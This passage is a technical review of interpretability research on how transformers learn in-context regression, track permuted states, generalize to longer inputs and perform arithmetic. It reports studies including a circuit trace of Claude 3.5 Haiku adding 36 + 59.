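The example also shows why one prompt isn't enough to tell which algorithm a model is using. With all ten examples, a single gradient step with η = 1/11 gives 0.45, the same as ridge. With only two of them, the gradient step gives 0.09 and ridge gives 0.33, because ridge adjusts to the number of examples while the learning rate stays fixed.

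### The number of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers on prompts with eight slopes and up to 16 examples, and compared their predictions with both formulas. With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like dMMSE and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge, well before dMMSE became a good approximation to ridge.

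The change looks gradual at any fixed amount of training, but more training has opposite effects below and above a threshold number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per task without adding tasks. The extra prompts made the networks more like dMMSE below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge above it, even on training tasks, where dMMSE has the lower loss. Longer training and larger batches gave the same threshold.

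Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks simply store all the training tasks imprecisely. They blurred each stored task in dMMSE by whatever amount gave the best results on new tasks, and the transformers still did better. They also tested the networks on new tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the networks did no better than dMMSE on these, and with 32,768 they did as well as ridge.

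The number of tasks needed roughly doubled each time the number of slopes doubled, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 slopes to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of slopes. Weight decay lowered this threshold but made predictions less accurate. In modular addition, by contrast, the dataset size at which a rule replaced a table did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

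Most of this evidence comes from the networks' outputs, but one comparison used their weights. Networks trained on many tasks lay in the same low-loss region of weight space as networks trained on unlimited tasks. High-loss barriers separated networks trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks from those trained on unlimited tasks. This is evidence that the networks learned different things, but it doesn't identify the steps they use to compute ridge regression. There is no obvious way to count the tasks in a body of text, so researchers can't yet apply the threshold to language models.

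### Ridge that fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tracked the same choice between dMMSE and ridge during training. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, on between one and 32,768 tasks or on an unlimited number. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between.

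In the networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge, then rose as the networks specialized and moved towards dMMSE. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this effect earlier. The error began to rise after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. Longer training thus replaced a general method with a memorized one, which is the opposite of grokking. Singh and colleagues saw a similar change when the copying strategy in their experiments faded.

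Carroll and colleagues also examined the networks' predictions on a training task they all shared. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of measurements varies. For networks with intermediate numbers of tasks, the paths bent towards ridge before turning to dMMSE. This method can produce curved paths even from random drift, so the result is convincing mainly because it agrees with the error on new tasks.

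They explain this using the trade-off between loss and complexity in singular learning theory, treating training steps like the number of examples. Networks approach ridge first because it is simpler, then move to dMMSE because its better fit matters more as the amount of data grows. To check this, they estimated the learning coefficient λ, a measure of complexity, for the fully trained networks. It rose with the number of memorized tasks and exceeded the value for ridge at about the number of tasks where networks began to pass through ridge during training, which is consistent with their explanation.

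But the check is incomplete. The estimated λ stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, although storing more tasks should require a more complex solution. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks were only approximating dMMSE beyond that point. They also could not measure dMMSE's complexity above the threshold, because no network there ended up at dMMSE.

### Predicting the choice from loss and complexity

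Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into a formula that predicts a network's outputs. They treat the network as a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing predictors:

prediction = p × memorizing + (1 − p) × generalizing

The share p depends on the log-odds η, which here has nothing to do with the learning rate:

p = 1/(1 + e^−η)

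η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity:

ΔK = log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

The two K values are the compressed sizes of the code and data needed to run each predictor. That leaves α, β and γ to fit. The exponent 1 − α makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps, consistent with how loss usually falls in training.

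As an invented example, let α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 10. After 2,500 steps, η is −5 and the memorizing share is under 1%. The shares are equal after 10,000 steps, and the memorizing share is over 99% after 22,500. Suppose that doubling the number of tasks raises the penalty ΔK to 15 and halves the loss advantage ΔL to 0.05. The crossover then comes after (15/0.05)², or 90,000 steps, which is nine times as late. In a run of ordinary length, the network would seem to use ridge regression throughout.

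Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on image-like classification with labelled examples, and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn. They compared it with 72 sets of 11 training runs across the three tasks, fitting only the formula's three constants for each set. In regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. Ridge and dMMSE often give similar answers, so some of this agreement is expected. A more demanding test compares p with the network's relative distance from the two predictors, which they had not used in the fitting. The correlation was 0.99 in regression and at least 0.98 in the other two tasks.

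The formula also fits poorly in some cases. With a constant learning rate, many networks stopped partway between the two predictors instead of fully memorizing. Lowering the learning rate during training helped, but how much depended on details such as the length of the run. In three of the classification settings, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the code size of the generalizing predictor by five to get a good fit, which suggests that compressed code is a poor guide to what is simple for a transformer. The formula applies only once both predictors describe the network better than cruder ones do, and Wurgaft and colleagues tested its predictions only on training tasks. It also describes only the network's behavior, so the close fit doesn't establish that the network contains two separate mechanisms.

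### Why ridge persists

If training followed singular learning theory, every network trained on a finite set of tasks would eventually switch from ridge regression to dMMSE. Researchers haven't seen this happen above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained some of their smaller networks for two million steps, four times the usual length, and the threshold didn't change.

Carroll and colleagues considered several reasons but reached no firm conclusion. The networks may lack the capacity to imitate dMMSE well enough. They have 2.65 million parameters and need only 2,896 numbers to store 362 tasks with eight slopes each, but they must also compare every stored task with the prompt. Training may have been too short, although going from 64 to 128 tasks delayed the turning point by a factor of only 1.6, and on that trend a network with 362 tasks would have turned after about 30,000 of its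 150,000 steps. The networks may also lose the ability to change, since the estimated λ fell in all of them at roughly the stage when they would have turned, and many weights in similar networks had collapsed to zero by then. Finally, gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian theory.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that networks above the threshold move only towards ridge. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors, but approached the memorizing one faster. They think all of these networks might memorize after very long training. In their formula, the crossover time can grow without limit as the two predictors become nearly identical, which would explain why ridge persists. But some runs stalled before memorizing fully, which is a reason not to extrapolate the formula that far. No experiment has yet trained a network above the threshold long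 enough to see it switch.

### The number of parameters

When there is an unlimited supply of tasks, more parameters make the general method more accurate. Garg and colleagues found that larger transformers had lower errors and could handle more slopes. The gains were often greatest on unusual prompts, such as those where the new x was in a different region from the examples, even when ordinary prompts improved only a little.

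With a fixed set of tasks, more parameters tend to favour memorization. In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for 4-layer networks and about eight times as high for 8-layer ones. With 8,192 tasks, more training prompts would therefore push the smaller network towards ridge and the larger one towards dMMSE. Widening or deepening the small network raised its threshold, but widening the large one made no difference, so the effect may level off. Carroll and colleagues tested two-layer networks of four sizes and found that the threshold rose slightly with size.

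Wurgaft and colleagues widened only the MLP layers and also saw more memorization. The fitted exponent β in their formula fell exponentially with width, so the penalty for complexity was smaller in wider networks. But width doesn't increase memorization on every task. In the image-labelling experiments of Singh and colleagues, wider networks kept copying for longer.

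## Tracking a changing state

Order matters in many tasks because each input changes a state that later inputs act on, whereas the order of the examples in a regression prompt doesn't affect the best answer. Researchers usually study state tracking with a version of the shell game. Each input is a permutation (an instruction to rearrange a row of cups), and the network has to give the arrangement after every move. Three cups can be arranged in 6 ways, and five cups in 120.

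### Seven compositions in three levels

The obvious method is to update the arrangement after each move. Combining eight permutations this way takes seven compositions, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before it.

A network can also combine neighbouring moves without knowing how the cups are arranged beforehand. Suppose one move swaps the left and middle cups and the next swaps the middle and right cups. Together they send the left cup to the right end and shift the other two one place to the left, whichever cups those are. So a network can combine eight moves into four pairs, the pairs into two groups of four, and those groups into one permutation. This still takes seven compositions, but those on the same level can happen at the same time, so there are only three levels. For 100 moves, this method needs seven levels, compared with 99 steps in a row for the step-by-step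 method.

Pairing suits a transformer, since each layer works on all positions at once. Let h(t, l) be the permutation that position t holds after layer l, starting with its own move. Each layer then computes

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

where the permutation on the left comes first. After one layer, each position holds the product of the last two moves, after two layers the last four, and after three the last eight. An attention head can fetch the first factor from the earlier position, and the MLP layer can do the multiplication. This is called an associative scan.

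### What a fixed number of layers allows

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that transformers can use this method to simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and the width depends only on the number of states. The paper calls a solution with far fewer layers than inputs a shortcut.

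Some automata have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. To decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, one attention head can add up the string and an MLP layer can check whether the sum is odd. Tracking three cups is only slightly harder. Every move rotates the row by 0, 1 or 2 places, and half of the possible moves then swap one fixed pair. Each swap reverses the direction in which later rotations count, so a network can count the swaps before each rotation, make the rotation negative if that count is odd, and add the rotations modulo 3.

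Tracking five cups can't be broken down into counters in this way. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Circuits for these problems have a fixed number of layers, gates that can each count any number of inputs, and a total number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in another class, NC1, whose circuits have two-input gates but a number of layers that can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that some NC1 problems are outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups over sequences of every length, even if its width grows polynomially with the length.

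A given network can still succeed up to some length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n inputs, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives 29 layers for 64 inputs, 33 for 128 and 77 for 262,144. Each doubling of the length adds four layers.

### More layers or wider layers

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs, and for every automaton at least one network was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length. The harder automata needed deeper networks. But they reported the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable, with accuracy sometimes rising and then falling.

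Merrill and Sabharwal measured the effects of depth and width separately. They trained transformers on the 60 even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce), which are as hard to track as all 120. For each network shape they recorded the longest sequence that the best run could track with at least 95% accuracy. With the width fixed at 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results fitted

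layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

and with six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, they fitted

n = 7.2 log₂(width) − 41.7

The first formula gives a length of about 23 for 6 layers, 55 for 12 and 310 for 24. In the second, doubling the width adds about seven inputs to the length. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of roughly 500 trillion to reach 310. Four widths are too few to establish the exact form of the relationship, but depth has a much larger effect than width, which agrees with the theory. Parameter count is a poor predictor of the length, because doubling the width roughly quadruples the weights in each layer, while doubling the depth only doubles the total.

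### Two algorithms in trained language models

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects to find out which method language models use. They first worked out what several candidate algorithms would look like inside a model.

Their main test was activation patching with two sequences that differed only in the first move. At one layer, they copied the activations for the first t positions from one run into the other. This copying has no effect once the first move's influence has passed to later positions. The number of early positions that can be copied without effect would grow by one per layer if the model updated the arrangement step by step, and would double per layer with pairing.

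It roughly doubled, and the share of sequences whose final arrangement a linear probe could read also grew roughly exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating or of the fixed-depth method for three cups, although that method needs the fewest layers on long sequences.

Some models used only the associative scan. The others first computed the parity of the arrangement, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to reach. Parity is easy to compute because it depends only on whether the number of odd moves is odd or even, not on their order. It rules out half of the possible arrangements, and these models then used a scan to choose among the rest.

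Several kinds of evidence distinguish the two groups. In the parity models, probes could read the parity from early layers, but could read the full arrangement only from much later ones. Some early attention heads in these models attended mostly to odd moves, while no head in the other group did. Patching the middle layers of a parity model also produced arrangements of the wrong parity, as expected if the model had already determined the parity separately. Li and colleagues stress that their proposed algorithms would produce these signs, but that the signs don't prove the models use those algorithms.

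Model size had little influence on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the plain scan and the parity version. Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity version if they started from random weights. Changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed which algorithm a model learned.

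Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on another task. Models that first learned to predict parity then used the parity algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the plain scan. Models that started from random weights and first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, where the most frequent symbols differed from document to document, always learned the plain scan. Training first on documents of purely random symbols had no effect.

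The parity models learned the parity of all 100 positions before they learned the arrangements, while the others learned both together. The parity models also generally took longer to train and did worse on longer sequences. As in the symbol-counting experiments of Edelman and colleagues, an easy partial solution came first and slowed progress. Here, though, the models kept parity as part of their final algorithm.

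### Knowing only part of the arrangement

Some transformers never learn more than the partial solution. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained one on permutations of four objects. After five million updates, it reliably gave the exact arrangement only up to the ninth move. From the 17th move to the 100th, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but in those cases it picked the correct arrangement only 8.28% of the time. This is about the 1 in 12 expected from random guessing, since 12 of the 24 arrangements have each parity.

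Shuffling the earlier moves hardly changed the transformers' predictions at these later positions, so the networks were evidently counting moves and ignoring their order. Zhang and Li proved that no method that ignores order can beat this kind of guessing on long sequences of random moves.

Four cups, unlike five, have a fixed-depth solution, so the limit on fixed depth can't explain the failure. The networks may have had too few layers for that solution, since the standard ones had only three or four, or training may have been unable to find it. The training signal may cancel out. When a network treats 12 arrangements alike, different examples push its weights in conflicting directions, and Zhang and Li measured an average push close to zero at later positions. But their attempts to alter the gradients did not help the network track longer sequences, so they leave the cause open.

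Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one input to the next, did better. Zhang and Li trained six of them on the even permutations of five objects. All six learned to track the arrangement almost exactly, although one later lost this ability. Each first spent a period at about one-third accuracy. During that period it tracked the positions of two of the five objects, which leaves three possible even permutations.

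This kind of partial knowledge can suggest which algorithm a network uses. Someone who knows where two cups are can follow them through any further move, but can't use that knowledge for pairing. If the first half of a sequence moves cup 1 to place 4, a summary of the second half that covers only the cups starting in places 1 and 2 doesn't include cup 1's next move. Parity works with both methods because the parities of two halves add, but a network that tracks only two cups is probably updating step by step. Zhang and Li saw such stages in recurrent networks but not in standard transformers.

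Zhang and Li confirmed that the recurrent networks used this information. They identified the three to seven directions in the memory that distinguished the two objects' possible positions, and replaced the values along them with those from a different sequence. Over the next 50 moves, 90.0–99.9% of predictions followed the positions from the other sequence. They say that AI tools wrote their experiment code and drafted some of the proofs, which they checked themselves, so an independent replication would be valuable.

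Recurrence does not guarantee success. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), a paper on efficient recurrent designs, tested several of them on sequences of 512 permutations after training them on sequences of 128. It reports low accuracy for every model on permutations of five objects.

### Longer sequences as a test of the algorithm

Testing a network on inputs longer than any it saw in training is a simple way to learn about its algorithm. The network should keep working if it learned a rule that applies at every length, and fail if its method is tied to particular lengths or positions. Li and colleagues' models performed perfectly up to about their training length and much worse beyond it. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports results on five objects suggesting that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each length.

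Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a network may fail on long sequences even if it has learned a scan perfectly. A seven-layer scan can cover at most 128 moves, for example, so it may fail at 200. Liu and colleagues found a different reason for failure on parity. Their transformers did badly on strings with unusual numbers of 1s, even at the training length, as we would expect if a network adds up the 1s and then relies on a memorized list of which totals are odd.

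In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a general rule for predicting when a transformer will generalize to longer inputs than it was trained on. They wrote programs in RASP-L, a small language in which each line needs at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops or branches, and its programs can compare positions or move to the next one but can't do other arithmetic on them. They conjectured that generalization is likely if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

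The experiments matched the conjecture. A short program can count from one number to another by reading the last number written, adding one and stopping at the target. Transformers trained on counts of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on counts of up to 150, but they did not generalize at all when every training sequence had the same length. Transformers also learned to sort and to find the most common symbol in inputs longer than those in training. They could copy longer sequences if no symbol occurred twice, because an induction head can then find the next symbol, but they failed when the sequences had only two distinct symbols. Without writing out intermediate steps, they did no better than chance at parity on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training.

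Zhou and colleagues also tested their idea of simplicity against a standard mathematical measure, the degree of a polynomial. They trained a transformer to say whether 20 bits were all 1s, using examples in which the last five bits were always 1. A rule that ignores those five bits fits the data and has a lower degree, but searching the whole string for a 0 is simpler in RASP-L. The transformer learned to check all 20 bits. This is good evidence that the simplicity bias depends on the architecture, although it comes from a single task.

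The conjecture is informal, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that a network's weights resemble the program. They had no practical way to find the shortest program for a task, or to say how far a network would generalize. More recent work replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, a formal language based on counting. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that a C-RASP program for a task guarantees generalization to longer inputs, but only for an idealized learner that trains on increasingly long inputs and settles on one algorithm.

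For tasks that a finite automaton can decide, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for checking whether a C-RASP program exists. In its experiments, transformers generalized well on tasks that passed the check, but their accuracy collapsed beyond the training length on tasks that failed it. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no general method can calculate from a C-RASP program what length of training examples is enough, and even for a restricted version of the language the bound on that length is exponential. In practice, transformers often need much shorter examples.

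### Writing down the state

When a language model writes an intermediate result, that text becomes part of its input for the next token. Each written token therefore allows another pass through all the layers. If a model writes the arrangement of the cups after each move, every pass has to compute only one composition, so a fixed number of layers can handle any number of moves.

Zhou and colleagues got models to generalize on parity by having them write out intermediate steps. They labelled each bit with a letter and had the model write the label of each 1 followed by the running parity. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 with labels a to e, the model writes "even", then "c, odd", then "d, even". After training on strings of up to 40 bits, every model had perfect accuracy on strings of 50. The labels matter because they let the model find its place without doing arithmetic on positions. On the most-common-symbol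 task, however, written steps that were themselves hard to produce in RASP-L lowered accuracy below that of models that wrote no steps.

The state also has to be available at the right moments. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutation tasks into code with print statements that reveal the state between operations. Transformers still failed at these tasks, while recurrent networks capable of tracking the state succeeded.

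In theory, a transformer can overcome the limit of its fixed depth by writing out enough steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that if the number of steps grows polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that with unlimited steps they can simulate any Turing machine. But Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers stay inside TC0 if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length. Increasing the number of layers at that rate, by contrast, is enough to track five cups.

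A network can also gain depth without gaining parameters by running the same layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, for any finite automaton, a fixed set of weights can simulate it on inputs of any length n if the network repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ n times. Networks can learn to use such loops, at least on small tasks. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), networks that adjusted the number of repetitions to the problem generalized to longer inputs better than the baseline methods, including on tasks with no known RASP-L program.

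## Arithmetic in language models

Language models can answer a short sum such as 36 + 59 without writing steps, so the procedure they use must fit into one pass through the layers. Researchers have described that pass in terms of neurons, geometry and paths between features, and their descriptions look quite different.

### Neurons for ranges and remainders

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. None had extra training on arithmetic. Most of the paper's detail comes from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has 32 layers. This model reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't add digit by digit as people do on paper.

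Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. MLP layers at that position then produce the answer, which probes could read accurately only from layer 16 onwards. When they kept this circuit and replaced everything else with its average activation, the correct answer kept 96% of its score, on a scale where zero is the score when the whole model is averaged.

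In each of the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough for the model to do arithmetic. Many of them respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's scores for answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each neuron acts as a heuristic that narrows down the answer, and Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

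In a made-up example, a bag of heuristics for 36 + 59 could contain four neurons that together pick out 95, though none of them can identify it alone. One responds to results from 88 to 97, one to results from 92 to 105, one to odd results and one to multiples of 5. If each neuron adds one point to every number that fits its pattern, 95 gets four points. The number 93 gets three because it isn't a multiple of 5, and 105 gets three because it is outside the first range.

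Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of pattern. Because people had defined the types after looking at neurons, a good match was partly to be expected. Switching neurons off is a better test. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts. When the researchers instead chose neurons whose patterns fit each prompt, removing them lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns.

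Unexpectedly, prompts that the model got wrong matched more of the bag's neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

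Nine values describe a number a well in these models. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A position on a circle combined with a steady increase along a line traces a helix, and here four circles share one line. To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the nine-value description of the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21 at the best layer. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.34, so the helix reproduced about 86% of the effect. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised the score by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the number of terms alone doesn't explain the result. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication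 by 1.5, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
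| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The straight-line part of the helix then rules out 195.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, move the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14–18 build the helix point for the answer, and layers 19–27 turn it into scores. The model could complete 80% of the prompts with about 1% of the neurons. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted lines and waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

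Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation itself. The layers receive points for 36 and 59 and produce a point for 95, but the operation in between is unknown. The Pizza algorithm is a reason for caution about assuming it is a rotation, because that algorithm also starts from circles and the Clock formula fits its scores fairly well. The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix point for the answer had less causal effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this model's more elaborate MLP layers lead it to use additional methods.

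### Errors of exactly ten

The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. If a candidate answer's score is the sum of the cosines of its angles from the correct answer on the helix's four circles, then for 36 + 59 the correct answer, 95, scores 4.00. The numbers 85 and 105 score 3.81 because they differ from 95 only on the largest circle, while the neighbouring numbers 94 and 96 score 1.12.

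Forgetting to carry the 1 would also give 85. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J was not significantly more likely to give an answer 10 too low when a sum needed a carry. They think the error occurs when the model converts a point on the helix into an answer.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found a similar gap between internal state and output. They tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model that processes numbers one digit at a time, on sums of three-digit numbers. Probes recovered the correct first digit of the answer from the last layers with over 90% accuracy, although the model got half of the problems wrong. Even if the probes were right on every problem the model solved, they must also have been right on about 80% of the problems it got wrong. A probe that represents digits as angles on a circle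 did about as well as a probe that was a small neural network.

The probe might be doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues argue against this because probes could read the individual digits of both inputs at layer 5, but could read the answer only in much later layers. This evidence helps but isn't conclusive, since a probe with only about 560 training examples could fail to learn addition even when the digits are available. They interpret their results as showing only that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer that the model doesn't fully use.

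### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, computes 36 + 59. They trained a separate network to represent the output of the model's MLP layers as a limited number of active features, then calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later ones.

The model computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One main path estimates the rough size of the answer: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the other main path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can reach the answer without carrying a digit.

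A lookup step of some kind is unavoidable. Before its threshold, a feature adds up separate contributions from the two inputs, so its total has the form

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

and it is active when f is above zero. It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4). A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't respond only to sums of 5. An earlier feature has to respond to particular combinations of inputs. The Clock algorithm meets the same requirement by multiplying coordinates.

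The researchers tested the paths by reversing features, setting each to the negative of its original value. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern isn't exact, since reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the expected 92.

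The model also uses the 6-and-9 feature outside explicit sums. In a list of academic citations, the feature was active where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, which is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. There is no obvious reason why a stored table of whole sums would be active there.

How much of the behaviour the trace explains is less clear. The auxiliary network's reconstruction error was about 22%, and the researchers chose not to measure how far their simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the answer. The trace therefore has no figure comparable to the 96% for Llama's circuit or the 75% for GPT-J's fitted neurons. Those two figures aren't comparable with each other either, because the 96% measures whether the circuit contains the right components, while the 75% comes from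 testing a formula for what the components read.

### How far the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models have no single arithmetic algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they have found one. Much of this disagreement disappears when we ask what a neuron reading the helix would look like. A neuron that follows the circle with period 10 responds to sums with a particular last digit, which is a remainder heuristic. A neuron that is active when

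cos(2π(s − 95)/100) > 0.95

responds to sums s from 90 to 100, which is a range heuristic, although it also needs the straight-line part to exclude sums above 189. The paths in Haiku fit both descriptions. The rough-size path resembles an imprecise reading of the largest circle and the line, and the last-digit path resembles the circle with period 10.

So the helix may describe how a model stores numbers, and the heuristics may describe how its neurons respond to them. The lookup features could be part of the operation that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate, but nobody has traced both in the same model. Some evidence doesn't fit this account. Haiku has features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which waves of these periods don't describe, and the important neurons in Llama 3 8B include patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

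Researchers still disagree about how unified the procedure is. If a model rotates all numbers in the same way, moving the stored position of 36 to that of 37 should raise the answer by one, whatever the second number is. If it uses separately learned rules, the same change could work for some sums and fail for others. GPT-J answers 80.5% of two-digit sums correctly. Its errors could come from gaps in such rules, but a uniform procedure with a noisy final step could also produce them.

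### The method Claude describes

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same features. The description is partly right, because the model does look up 6 and 9. But the trace contains no carrying step, and the model gets the tens digit from an estimate of the whole sum.

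A language model's explanation of how it adds can differ from the method it uses, which makes sense given how it learns each. Training text contains many explanations of addition by carrying, so the model learns to produce them. The circuit that adds forms through weight adjustments that make answers more accurate, and nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the circuit.

### Comparing lengths and weights

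Heuristics can also produce a recognizable pattern of errors. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The exact method converts both to the same unit. A cruder method compares the numbers (110 is larger than 1.2) and the units (metres are larger than centimetres) separately, then weighs the two cues against each other.

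They measured the difference between two quantities as

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

where r is the number, s is the size of the unit, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m the margin is about −0.04, so the second is slightly larger. Models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were accurate when the margin was large and much less so near zero.

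A model that converted units exactly, but with some noise, would also make mistakes when the margin is near zero. To separate the two explanations, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model preferred one answer to the other. Across all metric length comparisons, the true margin explained 69% of the variation, while two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 82%. For margins between −0.2 and 0.2, the true margin explained 2% and the two cues explained 76%. The model's preferences near the boundary were therefore systematic, which noise alone wouldn't produce. Changing the parts of the model's activations aligned with these cues also shifted its answers in the expected direction.

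This is stronger evidence against an exact procedure than the addition studies provide, but it comes from a different task. A model could compare units crudely and still add numbers by a more uniform method.

### Larger models and later checkpoints

Nikankin and colleagues used saved versions of Pythia-6.9B to test whether heuristics replace an earlier method during training. They examined step 23,000 of 143,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, and then every 10,000 steps. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each checkpoint, neurons that remained in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so they found no sign of a second method that could take over.

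Nothing in this run resembles grokking, although the model could have learned and lost an earlier method before step 23,000, and longer training might have changed the result.

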